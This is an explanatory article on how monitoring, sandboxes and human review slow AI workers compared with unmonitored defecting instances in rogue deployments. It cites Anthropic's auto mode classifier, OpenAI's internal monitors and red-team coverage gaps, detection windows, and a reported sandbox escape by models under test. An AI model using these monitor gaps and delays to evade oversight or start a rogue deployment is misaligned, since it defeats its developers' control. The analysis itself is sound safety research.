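# Speed differences between monitored AI workers and unmonitored defecting AI instances

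## What is the worry about monitored and unmonitored AI instances?

Companies that build large AI models also use copies of them to write software, run experiments and maintain parts of the companies' computer systems. Nobody can yet be sure how such a model will behave in every situation, so the companies watch the copies, limit what they can access and review their work. This oversight takes time. Some AI safety researchers therefore worry that a copy could escape oversight while still running on the company's own machines. It would have the same abilities as the supervised copies without their delays, so it might get more done in a day.

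Suppose two copies of one model are running in the same data centre, one supervised and one not. Each has a program to change and needs about twenty seconds to work out its next command. Another model spends ten seconds reading each of the supervised copy's commands before letting it run, and the copy can't plan its next step until it sees the result. The unsupervised copy's commands run at once. At this rate, 360 commands take the supervised copy three hours and the unsupervised copy two. These figures are invented, and the real delay may be far smaller or far larger.

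### The terms

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model, and a company may run thousands of instances of the same model at once. An instance works as an *agent* when it carries out a whole task step by step, using tools such as a command line and choosing each step based on the last result. A *monitored worker* is an instance that does its assigned work under the company's oversight. A *defecting instance* pursues something the company has not authorised, for whatever reason. It may have misread an instruction, or its training may have left it with an aim that nobody intended.

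*Oversight* covers monitoring, sandboxing and review. In monitoring, a person or another model reads what an instance does. A *sandbox* is a computing environment that limits what an instance can reach, so the effects of a bad command stay inside. In review, people or other models examine work before or after the company starts to rely on it.

The timing of a check affects speed more than its kind does. A *blocking check*, like the ten-second reading in the example, delays an action because it must finish before the action goes ahead. *After-the-fact review* happens once the action is over, so it causes no delay, but a defecting instance can carry on in the meantime. The *detection window* is the time from a defecting instance's first unauthorised action until somebody stops the instance. If an instance takes twenty seconds per command, a reviewer who is an hour behind has 180 commands to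 catch up on.

Delay also affects one instance differently from a whole workforce. *Latency* is how long one piece of work takes, and *throughput* is how much work a group completes in a given time. A company can recover lost throughput by running more workers. In the example, three monitored workers finish as many commands in an hour as two unmonitored ones. The chips can process other requests while a worker waits for its check, so most of the extra computing goes to the model that does the checking. Latency is harder to recover, because adding workers does not speed up a task in which each step needs the result of the one before.

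The *speed ratio*, *r*, is the speed of an instance free of oversight divided by the speed of the same instance under it. If an instance works for *w* seconds on each action and then waits *c* seconds for a check, then

*r* = (*w* + *c*) / *w*

which gives 1.5 for the two copies above. The ratio depends on the model's own pace as well as on the check. Suppose that a newer model needs five seconds a command instead of twenty, while the check still takes ten: *r* rises to 3, although the company has not added any oversight at all.

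### Rogue deployments

The worry is about AI instances that run where oversight does not reach, because an instance gains no speed by disobeying while monitors still read its every command. The usual name for this situation is a *rogue deployment*, a term Buck Shlegeris introduced in 2024 in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*. Redwood Research works on *AI control*, meaning safety measures designed to hold even if the model tries to get round them. Shlegeris defines a rogue deployment as "a deployment of your model where the safety measures are absent". The safety measures here are the ones a company applies to every use of the model, including use by its own staff.

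A deployment counts as rogue if it is missing safety measures, no matter who removed them. A model might start one, but so might a spy, an executive in a power struggle, or an employee who skips a safety step out of laziness. The argument about speed mostly concerns the narrower case of AI instances running without human knowledge or permission.

Rogue deployments can be external or internal. In an external deployment, someone, or the model itself, copies the model's weights out of the company. The weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The copy then runs on hardware the company does not control, and its new operator can retrain it to remove the effects of safety training. In an internal deployment, the model runs in the company's own data centre but outside the safety measures. Hackers who break in but cannot get the weights out can also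 create an internal deployment by running the model there and using it remotely.

Shlegeris considers the internal form underrated. A company may be able to prevent the theft of weights fairly simply, for example by capping how much data can leave the building, but an agent that does AI development may already have access to both the weights and the computing power. He acknowledges in the same Redwood Research essay that the internal form is easier to end, because the company knows where the machines are and can, at great expense, switch them all off. He also writes that the danger is greatest if AI workers do a lot of research with direct access to the weights. The internal form allows a cleaner comparison of speeds because both groups use the same model and the same chips, and differ mainly in oversight.

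Shlegeris argues that starting a rogue deployment could be much easier for a model than causing a catastrophe under oversight. A catastrophe here means a final outcome that nobody could accept, such as an AI system amassing power on a global scale. Causing one takes either a small number of wildly superhuman actions or a very large number of ordinary ones. Early powerful models will probably not be wildly superhuman, so they would need many actions, and under oversight each one gives the company another chance to notice. But a model with access to its own weights might need only twenty lines of simple code to start a rogue deployment, where it could take the many suspicious actions that a catastrophe requires without being monitored.

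This argument is mainly about whether instances are observed, but the essay's remarks on computing power make speed relevant. Rogue deployments could range from a small program that misuses a training job of 100 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) to control of most of a data centre. Redwood Research thinks even the small ones are dangerous, because ten GPUs running for one hour could allow thousands of unrestricted, sequential actions in search of a way to set up something more lasting. Three thousand actions in an hour is one every 1.2 seconds. If a check blocked each action for ten seconds, the same sequence would take more than nine hours, long enough for a night shift to end and someone to look at the logs.

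### Who pays the tax

The worry about speed is stated directly in a discussion of how to make much more powerful AI safe. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argued that companies should try very hard to hand *alignment research*, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, to AI workers. Working out how to build superintelligence safely may require an enormous amount of work in little time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. Carlsmith's milestone is AI that does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Automating alignment research has wide support. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call it a leading proposal, but criticise it, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute.

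Carlsmith expected that any AI able to take control from humans would also be able to do alignment research. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, doubted this in an online discussion of the essay. He thought a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's talents would probably be better at seizing power than at research. He added that if there is an alignment tax, or control tax, the AIs doing alignment research are paying it and "the AIs attempting takeover are not". This point holds even if AIs are equally good at both tasks.

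*Alignment tax*, or safety tax, was by then a familiar phrase. LessWrong's community reference entry *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra money, developer time or computing power, or the loss of performance, involved in making sure that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. The tax can range from zero, where there is no reason to build the unaligned system, to the loss of all performance, where the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. Neither this entry nor the EA Forum's *alignment tax* credits anybody with coining the term. Both draw on the researcher Paul Christiano for the two ways to deal with the tax, which are to get companies and governments to pay it or to reduce it until they are willing to. The EA Forum entry lists a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues as further reading, so the subject had reached the machine-learning literature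 by that year.

*Control tax* applies the same metaphor to AI control. Its origin is also unclear, and Byrnes uses the term in passing, as if readers would know it. A company incurs much of an alignment tax while it builds a model, and a well-aligned model might then run as fast as any other. A control tax continues for as long as the model works, because each new action needs watching. *Oversight tax* is a plainer name for the extra time, computing power and human attention that this ongoing oversight requires.

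Carlsmith's reply to Byrnes relies on much the same distinction. If the tax is the burden of making AI more capable without losing control of the result, rogue AIs that wanted to improve themselves would face it too, since they would also want successors that shared their aims. If the tax instead consists of handicaps that humans place on AIs they do not fully trust, including those they employ as alignment researchers, rogue AIs that had escaped human control could remove those handicaps. Carlsmith grants that this is an advantage but notes that the AIs would have to escape first.

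That reminder is somewhat persuasive. Until an instance has escaped, it works under the same checks as the other AI workers, and the escape itself is risky and gives monitors a chance to see it. The reminder is less persuasive for an internal rogue deployment, which does not need to move any weights past the company's defences. Carlsmith was thinking of exfiltration, and Shlegeris's argument that an internal rogue deployment is easier to start partly answers his point.

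Neither of them claimed to know how big the tax is. Byrnes remarked that people's intuitions differ wildly, and gave an extreme case in which AI could improve itself at explosive speed but humans judged this too dangerous to allow. The obedient AIs would then hold back while the rogue ones went ahead, and the tax would be astronomical. This tax would come from limits on what AI workers may do at all, rather than from a ten-second wait, so its size can't be determined from evidence about how long checks take.

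### Three premises

Put in order, the worry about speed is an argument with three premises:

1. Oversight slows monitored workers.
2. Defecting instances escape the slowdown.
3. The difference is large enough, in a contest where speed matters, to change the result.

How much workers are slowed by oversight depends on how many checks they must wait for. Carlsmith points out that people could read automated research as it comes out and step in only when they find a problem, so the research need not wait for them. But later work would then build on results nobody has checked yet. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is a serious problem in alignment research even without AI sabotage, because so many of the tasks are hard to supervise, and the result could be a convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessment. A careful company may therefore want people to check some work before anything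 else depends on it, even if it were certain that none of its instances was defecting.

Defecting instances in a rogue deployment escape the slowdown almost by definition, since the safety measures are absent there, but a defecting instance that stays at its assigned post still works at the monitored pace. Redwood Research describes several catastrophes of the second sort, in which, for example, a model slips small, well-chosen errors into safety research over a long period. Even outside the measures, an instance that must not be noticed has to spend time and effort on hiding and pass up some opportunities, which could cancel part or all of what it gains by avoiding checks. How easily instances could get outside the measures is partly an empirical question, on which the independent evaluator METR published findings in 2026.

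Whether a speed ratio of 1.5 changes the result depends partly on how many instances each side has. Let *s*, the *compute share*, be the fraction of the company's computing power that defecting instances use. If *s* is 0.01 and *r* is 1.5, the defecting instances together do about 1.5% as much work as the monitored ones, so they would lose badly in a contest of total output. They do better in a race to finish one chain of steps inside the detection window, where latency matters and the size of the other side's workforce may not. Christiano's strategy-stealing argument holds that AIs loyal to humans could copy any good strategy their rivals found, provided they held most of the resources, but a heavy enough oversight tax would make the copy slower than the original. For some kinds of harm, speed matters little. Shlegeris mentions the possibility that a model could corrupt its successor's training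 in a handful of actions, and a ten-second wait for each one would not stop it.

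## How much do automated checks and sandboxes slow AI workers?

The ten-second check in the earlier example was only an illustration. Real checks slow the work in three ways. A worker may have to wait for the result of a check before it acts. The check also uses computing power that could have run more workers. And any check will sometimes block a harmless action, and the worker must then find another way to do the job or ask a person for help. Companies rarely publish figures for all three.

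It matters which kind of overhead a published figure describes. Waiting and wrongly blocked actions increase latency, while extra computing mostly reduces throughput. A company could spend 20% more on computing to monitor its workers without making them much slower than unmonitored instances.

### A formula for the slowdown

The earlier formula for the speed ratio assumed that every action waits for a check. In practice companies check only some actions. Let *f* be the share of steps that wait for a check, *d* the mean delay when they do, and *t* the mean time a step takes without any check. Then

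*r* = 1 + *f* · *d* / *t*

Suppose a worker takes 30 seconds a step, and half of its steps wait for a 2-second check. The average step then takes 31 seconds, so *r* is about 1.03. An unmonitored instance would need 58 minutes for work that takes the monitored one an hour.

The same check slows a fast worker by a larger factor than a slow one, as in the earlier example. However, the checker is usually a language model too, and faster chips speed up both. *d*/*t* then depends roughly on how much text the checker writes before reaching a verdict, compared with how much the worker writes in a step. A checker that answers with a single word takes far less time than one that writes out its reasoning.

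Rare but long delays can slow workers more than frequent short ones. If one step in a thousand waits half an hour for someone to look at it, *r* is 1.06. That slowdown is nearly twice the one from the 2-second check on every second step.

Wrong blocks need one more term. If the check wrongly blocks a share *p* of the steps it examines, and each wrong block costs the worker *b* seconds, then

*r* = 1 + *f* · (*d* + *p* · *b*) / *t*

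Academic studies of control protocols, the rules that decide which actions are checked, generally measure how much useful work is lost or how many actions are examined. They seldom measure how much time the checks take. The most relevant evidence on speed comes from systems that AI companies already run.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

One such system is auto mode, a blocking check that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched in March 2026 for its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code edits files and runs commands for a user, and it originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, a second model decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) notes that auto mode is also the default for all Claude Code use inside the company, so the check applies to Anthropic's own AI workers.

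Many actions skip the check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. The first covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files and searching code, plus any narrow permissions the user has set. The second covers edits to files inside the project folder, which skip the check because people can review and undo them later through version control. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. This tier includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, changes to files elsewhere on the machine, and any attempt to start further agents.

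The first two tiers reduce *f* where mistakes are easiest to reverse. Auto mode also limits how far users can reduce *f* themselves. It suspends rules that would let an agent run arbitrary code, because under those rules the commands that could do the most damage would bypass the classifier.

For actions in the third tier, Anthropic reduces *d* by checking in two stages. The classifier first answers yes or no in a single token (a word or part of one), with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass this filter and run immediately. If the filter flags an action, the same model checks it again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Only the final instruction differs between the two checks, so the second can reuse almost all of the processing from the first. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier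 commands. Anthropic left those out mainly to keep them from misleading the classifier, but this also shortens its input.

Anthropic tested the filter alone and then the two stages together:

| | Fast filter alone | Filter and second look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls by staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases of an agent going beyond its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
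| Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look prevents about 95% of the wrong blocks, but it lets through roughly two and a half to three times as many dangerous actions. The 17% is uncertain because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook a vague request from the user for permission to take a drastic step.

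In exchange, the company gets faster workers. Assume as before that a step takes 30 seconds and a check takes 2, and that each wrong block adds one extra step. If 8.5% of actions are wrongly blocked, retries add an average of 2.55 seconds to each checked step, which is more than the check itself takes. At 0.4%, they add 0.12 seconds. The second look adds time only to the actions that the filter flags, so under these assumptions it saves time overall if it takes less than about 29 seconds.

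Wrong blocks also accumulate over a long task. When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and turns to a person. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, auto mode ends the process. If wrong blocks came at random, the filter alone would produce twenty in about 235 checked actions, and the two stages together would produce twenty in about 5,000. An agent that takes 30 seconds a step and has every step checked would therefore be stopped after about two hours with the filter alone, and after nearly 42 hours with both stages.

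None of Anthropic's three accounts of auto mode gives the delay in seconds. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, mentions only a possible "small impact on token consumption, cost, and latency". In August 2026 Anthropic said auto mode adds a small number of extra tokens per tool call, and stopped charging most individual and team subscribers for them. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, saw at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. By then Anthropic had given the classifier more information about the agent's surroundings, and its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks by the safety organisation Apollo Research had fallen from 12% to 7%. Those attacks are more malicious than anything in ordinary work, so the 7% is not an update of the 17%.

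The same August article reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). This doesn't show that the check itself makes workers faster, because many of the other customers have to stop and approve commands by hand, and people who adopt a new feature early may be more productive anyway. To measure *r*, Anthropic would have to compare auto mode with agents that face no check. The design suggests that *r* would be close to 1 for ordinary coding, because the check adds a one-token verdict to only some steps, while the worker may write hundreds of tokens in a step and then wait for a program to run.

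### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI at first avoided the delay entirely by monitoring its internal coding agents only after each session had ended, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. The monitor, which used GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed the full record, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes. It categorised any suspicious behaviour, rated its severity, and alerted staff to cases that needed human review. It covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic. No worker waited for it, so *f* was zero and *r* was 1.

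The trade-off was slower reaction. An unauthorised action in the first minute of a four-hour session could take four and a half hours to catch even with a perfect monitor, and longer if staff were slow to respond. OpenAI acknowledged that a faster monitor would be better for security and might eventually allow actions to be checked before they are carried out. The monitor required little human attention. In five months it read tens of millions of records and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day, many of them caused by OpenAI's own staff testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity.

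OpenAI changed this system several times during 2026, moving towards checks that can interrupt a worker. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a monitor for a model that works by itself for very long periods. The monitor follows a session as it develops and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. A worker under this kind of monitor runs at full speed until something looks wrong and then stops completely, so the slowdown depends almost entirely on false alarms. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it gives no figures for how common they were.

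A larger revision followed in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor with several stages. Classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use much more computing power to examine the model's actions, its reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitor detects something concerning. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

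This rule shortens the detection window considerably, because the monitor no longer waits for the session to end. If both periods ran to their limits, an hour would still pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, enough time for 180 commands at the pace of the earlier example. The rule delays an innocent worker very little as long as staff answer quickly. If they can't decide, the worker stops even though it has done nothing wrong.

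By the autumn the system had grown further. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: probes of internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* named blocking safeguards alongside sandboxing and monitoring. So OpenAI's oversight of its models now includes some checks that happen early enough that they can delay work.

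The average slowdown depends partly on how much work is monitored, since unmonitored work isn't slowed by monitoring, whether or not anyone intended to exempt it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August, examining OpenAI's monitoring. One of their main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' activity it covered. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR found 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that staff ran through OpenAI's general programming interface, using models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, the estimate was about 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions.

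The high coverage that OpenAI reported in March was for coding agents, and the outside estimate for those agents is nearly as high. The gap was in other agentic work. The exercise covered the system as of 21 July, before the August expansion, so the gap may be smaller now.

### Computing power

The August changes also produced the clearest public figure for how much computing it takes to monitor AI workers. OpenAI said monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored (inference is running a model, as opposed to adjusting it in training). This share varies substantially by type of work. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or evaluations. For Astra, a stronger model, it requires monitoring for all tool use.

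The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing is under such monitoring, so the 20% figure does not show how much compute the whole company uses for it. The overhead seems to have lasted, however. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's safety documentation from September 2026, describes OpenAI as using substantial compute to monitor broadly, including inside the company.

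A 20% overhead reduces the total amount of work done without making each worker 20% slower. Workers don't have to wait for the classifiers, which examine internal activity that the model produces anyway, or for the compute-intensive investigators, which run only when something looks suspicious. If the number of chips is fixed and the monitors share them with the workers, the company gets 1/1.2, or about 83%, of the output it would get without monitoring. It can make up the difference with 20% more computing power.

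A defecting group gains little by avoiding this overhead. With 1% of the chips and no monitors, it would produce about 1.2% as much as the monitored workers instead of about 1%, and its individual steps would finish no sooner.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show how much a check's design can affect the computing it needs. They were built to stop users from misusing a model, for example to get help with chemical weapons, and not to catch defecting AI workers, so only their overhead is relevant here. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early prototype needed a lot of computing and refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and needed a "moderate" amount of extra computing, which NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts* puts at 23.7%.

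Later in 2025 Anthropic tried to reduce the computing needed for checks by reusing calculations that the model already performs. A large language model passes each token through many layers in turn, and the best method added only one layer's worth of computing. It detected slightly more than a separate classifier that added about 25% to the model's computing. The researchers cautioned that people should try to defeat the method before anyone relied on this result.

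The next version of the system uses the same idea and adds only about 1% to the compute required, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. A probe that uses very little compute checks the model's internal activity in every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. About 5.5% of exchanges go to this second stage, according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*. The 1% figure is plausible, because if the second classifier uses about as much compute as the whole 2025 system did, running it on 5.5% of exchanges adds 1.3%.

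*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a fortyfold reduction in compute compared with a baseline classifier in the same paper. Compared with the 2025 version, the reduction is about 24 times, from 23.7% compute overhead to about 1%. The new system's refusal rate on real traffic is 0.05%, so it does not seem to have reduced compute by blocking more harmless requests.

Auto mode, the new constitutional classifiers and OpenAI's August monitor all run a heavier check only on cases that a lighter one has flagged. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent research, reports that Google DeepMind has also deployed probes of this kind. The gap between Anthropic's 1% and OpenAI's 20% probably reflects the difficulty of the question. A single exchange is often enough to show whether somebody is asking for a weapon, but judging whether an agent has exceeded its instructions may require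 checking hours of work against what the user allowed. The 1% is therefore not a good guide to the overhead of monitoring AI workers, although it shows that the second version of a safeguard can have much less overhead than the first.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox slows a program mostly when the program opens a file, starts another program or uses the network, because the sandbox has to intercept the request or pass it on. Pure calculation runs on the same processor at nearly the same speed. A sandbox that barely affects one long calculation can therefore noticeably slow a program that makes thousands of small requests.

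An AI worker usually slows down less than the programs it runs. The model does its thinking on separate machines, and only its commands go through the sandbox. Let *g* be the share of a step that the worker spends running commands, and *k* the factor by which the sandbox lengthens them. Then

*r* = 1 + *g* · (*k* − 1)

Suppose commands take up 6 seconds of a 30-second step, and the sandbox makes them take 9. The step now takes 33 seconds, so *r* is 1.1. If another worker spends 90% of its time waiting for large programs to build, the same 50% slowdown gives an *r* of 1.45. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why no single figure for sandbox overhead would apply to all AI workers.

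Setting up and maintaining a sandbox may cause the larger delay. Anthropic called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" when explaining why it built auto mode. Somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. If a worker lacks access to something it needs, it stops until an engineer provides it, which can take hours or days, whereas a classifier takes seconds.

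Security measures slowed OpenAI's research substantially in the summer of 2026. In July, models that it was testing broke out of a sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It also began requiring stronger sandboxes for untrusted code and tighter separation from the internet. OpenAI said that meeting the new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, partly to strengthen these environments and partly to extend the monitoring. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads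 had yet to move to the new environments, and the largest planned training run was on hold.

Averaged over a year, a two-week stop gives an *r* of 52/50, or 1.04, for the work it affects. That is about the same as the 2-second check on half of all 30-second steps, though the two would feel very different to a company. A brief check gives a defecting instance a small advantage at every step, while a stop gives it no advantage for fifty weeks and then, if it is running somewhere the stop doesn't apply, two weeks in which the monitored workers make no progress. Such a stop is a small, real case of the extreme tax that Byrnes imagined.

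OpenAI's chip use shows that these delays affected particular projects much more than the company's total output. *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (The Next Web) reports that the allocation of AI chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after new restrictions on those models. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis, and that total use dropped by only about 2%.

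The chips stayed busy running weaker models, but experiments that needed Astra had to wait, and a rogue deployment of Astra would have gained on them during the wait. The order in which projects resume therefore matters as much as the average delay. OpenAI chose to move safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first, which shortens the wait for the kind of AI research that Carlsmith most wanted to protect.

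## How much does human review slow them?

People take longer than classifiers to check an action, and they are often busy or asleep when an AI worker needs an answer. Suppose that a worker takes 30 seconds a step, and that 2% of its steps wait half an hour for a person's approval. By the earlier formula for the slowdown,

*r* = 1 + 0.02 × 1,800 / 30 = 2.2

A task of 1,000 steps then takes 18 hours and 20 minutes, including ten hours of waiting. An unmonitored instance would finish it in 8 hours and 20 minutes.

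### Faster agents and the same people

If a new model needs only three seconds a step and people answer no sooner than before, *r* rises to 13. The unmonitored instance now finishes the task in 50 minutes, while the monitored worker needs 10 hours and 50 minutes. Ten of those hours are twenty half-hour waits for people to answer, which improving the model can't shorten.

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The parts of a process that do not speed up cap the pace of the whole. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the law to explain why human code review became a bottleneck at the company in 2026, as staff and their agents produced more code. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

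Automated checks can speed up along with the workers, but a person's reading speed stays roughly the same. The human part of the oversight tax therefore grows in proportion to the agents' speed, unless a smaller share of steps needs human review. To hold *r* at 2.2 with the faster model, the company would have to send 0.2% of steps to human reviewers instead of 2%. Reviewers would still see one step for every 25 minutes of the agent's working time, but the agent would take 500 steps between reviews instead of 50.

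Anthropic sends far fewer steps than that to people for review. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes public measures of how well companies oversee their agents and gives Anthropic's own figures. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on those figures, says that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that its live monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system, which reads finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person.

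Even if every blocked action waited half an hour for human review, *r* would be only about 1.001 at 30 seconds a step and 1.01 at three seconds. People at Anthropic now barely delay an agent's individual steps. Most of the delay they cause probably comes later, when they review the finished code.

### Queues

The half-hour wait was an assumption. In practice the wait depends on how many other items the reviewer has to deal with first.

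Suppose that one reviewer can handle ten items an hour, or one every six minutes. If eight arrive in an average hour, each spends half an hour with the reviewer, counting both the wait and the review itself. If 9.5 arrive, each spends two hours. At ten or more the backlog keeps growing, and so does the delay, without limit. The general rule is

average delay in hours = 1 / (items the reviewer can handle per hour − items that arrive per hour)

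The delay rises so steeply because items arrive unevenly. A reviewer cannot work ahead when the queue is empty, so they need spare time to clear the clusters that arrive later. That spare time falls from a fifth of the reviewer's time at eight items an hour to a twentieth at 9.5.

The rule assumes that a single reviewer works around the clock and takes items in order. It also assumes that items arrive randomly and independently, and that review times vary randomly around the six-minute average. Items would wait less if they arrived at even intervals, or if two reviewers shared a queue. With two reviewers and sixteen items arriving per hour, each item would take about 17 minutes instead of 30.

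Work waits longer for review when it arrives in clusters, and AI workers may well produce it that way. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight that have finished code changes ready for review by morning. In a queue like that, the first change waits most of the night for a reviewer, and the last waits until all the others have been reviewed.

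Human review therefore slows faster agents more, for two reasons. They lose more steps during each wait, as the first calculation showed, and they submit more items an hour, which makes the waits longer.

### One task or many

A worker can do another task while it waits for a person's approval. The 30-second worker needs an approval after every 25 minutes of work, so if it switches tasks whenever it has to wait, it sends the reviewer 2.4 items an hour. Four such workers send 9.6, and the reviewer can just keep up. Each item takes two and a half hours to come back, so a task that needs twenty approvals spends about 50 hours waiting. But the workers are never idle, and together they complete as much work as they would without review.

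Starting further tasks stops helping when the agents get faster. At three seconds a step, a single worker sends 24 items an hour for review, more than twice what the reviewer can handle, so further tasks only lengthen the queue. To keep its AI workers from standing idle, the company then has to find more reviewers or send them fewer items.

Switching to other tasks while they wait for review does not help monitored workers finish a chain of dependent steps sooner, such as a series of experiments. Waiting for people would therefore hurt them most when they are racing a defecting group, for example to find and close a security hole.

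### Approving commands

Many Claude Code users still approve or reject each command themselves. Anthropic found that they approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for harmless commands, but Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading. Users look harder at larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan also interrupts the work only once, while individual commands can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

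Many users have reduced the number of permission requests they get. At some point, 62% have either turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Business customers with auto mode, which lets a classifier approve agents' actions in place of a person, produce about 25% more pull requests than those without it. If auto mode caused the whole difference, manual approval would be reducing the other customers' output by a fifth. But the customers who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway.

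Two studies of AI coding tools suggest how large such differences can be. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the early adopters at one software company were producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues even before they used AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looked for a different bias, which arises because people often take up a new tool when they are about to be busy. Programmers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan without AI features, more than doubled their commits (saved sets of code changes) in the first week, but the increase soon disappeared. Anthropic could avoid both problems by giving auto mode to a random half of the customers who want it.

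Manual approval also catches few dangerous commands. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%.

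The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed. Using both checks would therefore have caught 943 commands instead of 937, an improvement of about half a percentage point, but every request would have had to wait for a person.

The testers' attention also declined as they worked. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

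The testers had no real project at risk, so an engineer working on the company's own database might well catch more than 13.6%. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

Anthropic's data from real use point the same way. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users also chose their own mode, so the comparison has the same weakness as the 25% figure. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That seems sensible, since a person who sees three requests a day can probably give each one more attention than a person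 who has just clicked through fifty.

### Reviewing finished code

Code review usually happens once per pull request, so it interrupts an agent less often than approving commands does, but each review takes longer. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The researchers' main estimate is that a developer's own use of AI multiplied the number they opened by about 1.5. They could not tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI, and the 1.5 estimate is itself uncertain because developers chose when and how heavily to use AI.

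The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

The delays look much like those of a reviewer near full capacity. Among merged pull requests that received written comments from a person, the slowest tenth originally took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still around 73 in 2026. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge, after adjusting for the author, the month and the size of the change.

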